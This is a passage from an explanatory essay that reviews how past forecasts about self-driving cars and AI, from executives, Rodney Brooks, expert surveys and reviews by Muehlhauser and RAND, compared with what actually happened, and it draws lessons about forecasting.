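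| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012: ordinary people will ride in them within five years | Selected Phoenix residents did in 2017, with a safety driver; the public could ride without one from 2020 |
| Musk, December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | Not by 2017 |
| Musk, October 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Not by the deadline |
| Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |
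| Musk, October 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | By November the plan was to double a fleet of about 30 |

Brin came closest, with the least demanding forecast. It required cars to serve only some people in some place, whereas the promises of Musk and GM depended on cars that could drive almost anywhere.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a longer list in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), which reproduces twenty predictions about self-driving by company executives, most of them from around 2017. Eighteen had deadlines up to 2025, and by his count none of them had come true, even late. His count is slightly harsh on predictions about taxis, since he doesn't regard a service as truly driverless if remote staff help the cars, but a more generous count would show the same pattern.

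A rough calculation shows how the 2005 race could mislead people about dates. In the seven months to July 2005, the average distance between serious failures of Stanley, the winning car, doubled about every seven weeks, and the car then drove its last 418 test miles without one. Human drivers have a crash with a serious injury about once in 4.8 million miles, according to the benchmark Waymo uses. That is about 11,000 times Stanley's 418 miles, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because not every software failure would cause such a crash. Closing the gap would take 13 to 14 doublings, which would have taken less than two years at Stanley's early pace, but until 2019 at one doubling a year.

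Progress tends to slow because engineers fix the common failures first and the remaining ones are rare and varied. Some appear only once a service is large, so a demonstration with a few cars can't reveal them. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and, in some cases, to request confirmation from staff. This had worked during smaller outages. This time the cars met more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

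### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions of his own, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. Most give a year before which something will *not* happen. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, brought them up to date in the summer of 2026. These are the ones closest to navigation and learning:

| Prediction | Date | Position by summer 2026 |
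| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Waymo already had a service much like this in San Francisco |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Five cities in 2025, with ten planned for 2026 |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration, according to Brooks |
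| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts large language models, from 2023 |

His record is much better than that of the executives, partly because his predictions are worded in a way that makes them easier to get right. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 comes true if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks is wrong only if he is too pessimistic, as he was on the first row. He acknowledges that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" what he had described, about eight years early, but objects that people still help the cars behind the scenes. That help affects the cost of the service, as the power cut showed, but a passenger who rides across the city with nobody at the wheel would still say that the service Brooks described had arrived.

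The score in the last row is also generous. In his January scorecard, Brooks explains that language models use the same kind of network that won in computer vision, only with many more layers. That makes it hard to see how they can be "beyond deep learning". He admits that in 2018 he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

Brooks says forecasters confuse how fast research ideas appear, how fast excitement grows, how fast companies deploy a technology, and how fast it changes the economy. His own record fits this, since he has judged deployment more reliably than research. Even on deployment he was sometimes too optimistic. He thought electric cars might reach 30% of US sales as early as 2027, but their share was below 8.5% in 2025. On research, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported his January 2024 warning that another "AI winter",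 a collapse of interest and funding, might be imminent. Almost three years later it had not come.

### What people concluded from AlexNet

After AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, people disagreed about how far its method would reach. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in The New Yorker that November that Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had built the network, had made a better ladder, but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. He accepted that deep learning worked for speech as well as pictures, but he saw no obvious way for it to perform logical inference. In 2015 Christopher Manning, who studies language and computing at Stanford, noted that higher-level language tasks had not seen the dramatic gains made in vision and speech. He thought such gains might be possible only in signal processing, meaning work on raw sound and images.

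Manning's caution was reasonable in 2015, since he described the results accurately, but it was soon out of date. Google moved its translation service to neural networks the following year, and language became the field where deep learning advanced most. Progress in Go was also faster than expected. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating the best human players would take perhaps ten more years. AlphaGo beat one of them in 2016, using convolutional layers that treated the board much like a small picture.

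The people who took AlexNet as a sign of a general method were therefore right, and they had decent grounds at the time, which did not depend on its error rate being close to a human's. Similar networks had already reduced errors in speech recognition, and in the same autumn Hinton's students won a contest to predict how molecules would behave as drugs, so the approach worked on more than photographs. AlexNet also learned its own features, so nobody had to design new ones for each subject.

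A forecaster in 2012 could have had good reasons to bet on deep learning, but would have been wrong to expect AlexNet itself to develop into a general system. Language models also needed the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. The forecaster could not have known when deep learning would produce a system able to hold a conversation.

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Image classifiers did become good at finding many kinds of disease in scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists because the job also involves deciding which scan to take, comparing it with a patient's history and advising other doctors. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

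### Forecasts that were too late

Failed optimistic forecasts can also mislead people, because a missed deadline shows only that the forecaster got the date wrong, not how much work remains. In 2001 an article in the magazine American Heritage cited the old forecasts by Minsky and Simon, called AI a myth, and said that thinking computers were now far off. AlexNet won its contest eleven years later.

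Experts have since put some dates much too late. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do particular tasks. These are some of the median dates at which they gave an even chance of success:

| Task | Median date | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat top professionals in 2019 |
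| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | Language models did it by 2021 |
| Write a good history essay for high school | 2026 | Language models did it by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Language models did it in 2025 |

The researchers were about right on poker. They expected laundry, the only one of the three tasks that needs hands, a little too soon, and the Putnam mathematics competition 25 years too late. Since they erred in both directions, it would be misleading to call experts optimists or pessimists in general. Some of them may have placed the Putnam so late because it is very hard for people.

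### What reviews of past forecasts conclude

Muehlhauser found that the history of AI only partly supports the common argument that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic because researchers have always promised too much. Extreme optimism about general intelligence was mostly confined to 1956 to 1973, and people often exaggerate even that. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, commercial programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a meeting in 1984 to warn each other while enthusiasm was still high.

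He also asked whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thinks he might have if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon's view, especially if he had read Dreyfus. He admits that nobody can really know this about themselves in hindsight.

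His main warning is about the sample. He found that about 70% of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI in one collection came from three sources: the field's founders, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compiled the collection, and some of the forecasters belonged to the institute's circle. Forecasts gathered from ordinary machine-learning researchers might have given quite different dates. Most early AI papers gave no date, so the sceptics who wrote some of them are missing from the collection.

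*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, reaches similar conclusions about newer forecasts. Nobody can score predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way people score weather forecasts, because the event happens only once and, on the review's definition, had not happened yet. Someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may be bad at predicting AGI. The review cites an analysis of 95 past predictions that found experts' predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". This is a reason to give experts' dates little weight, but not a reason to doubt their knowledge of what a particular system can do.

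Sarma and colleagues put more trust in the direction of change. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In the latest large survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. This agreement is some evidence, but probably weaker than it appears, because the forecasters read the same news and often one another's work. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead to shared errors.

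The same survey gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The main difference between the questions was that one was about tasks and the other about occupations. If a change of wording can move experts' answers by that many years, most of them probably don't have a worked-out path from today's systems to the date they give.
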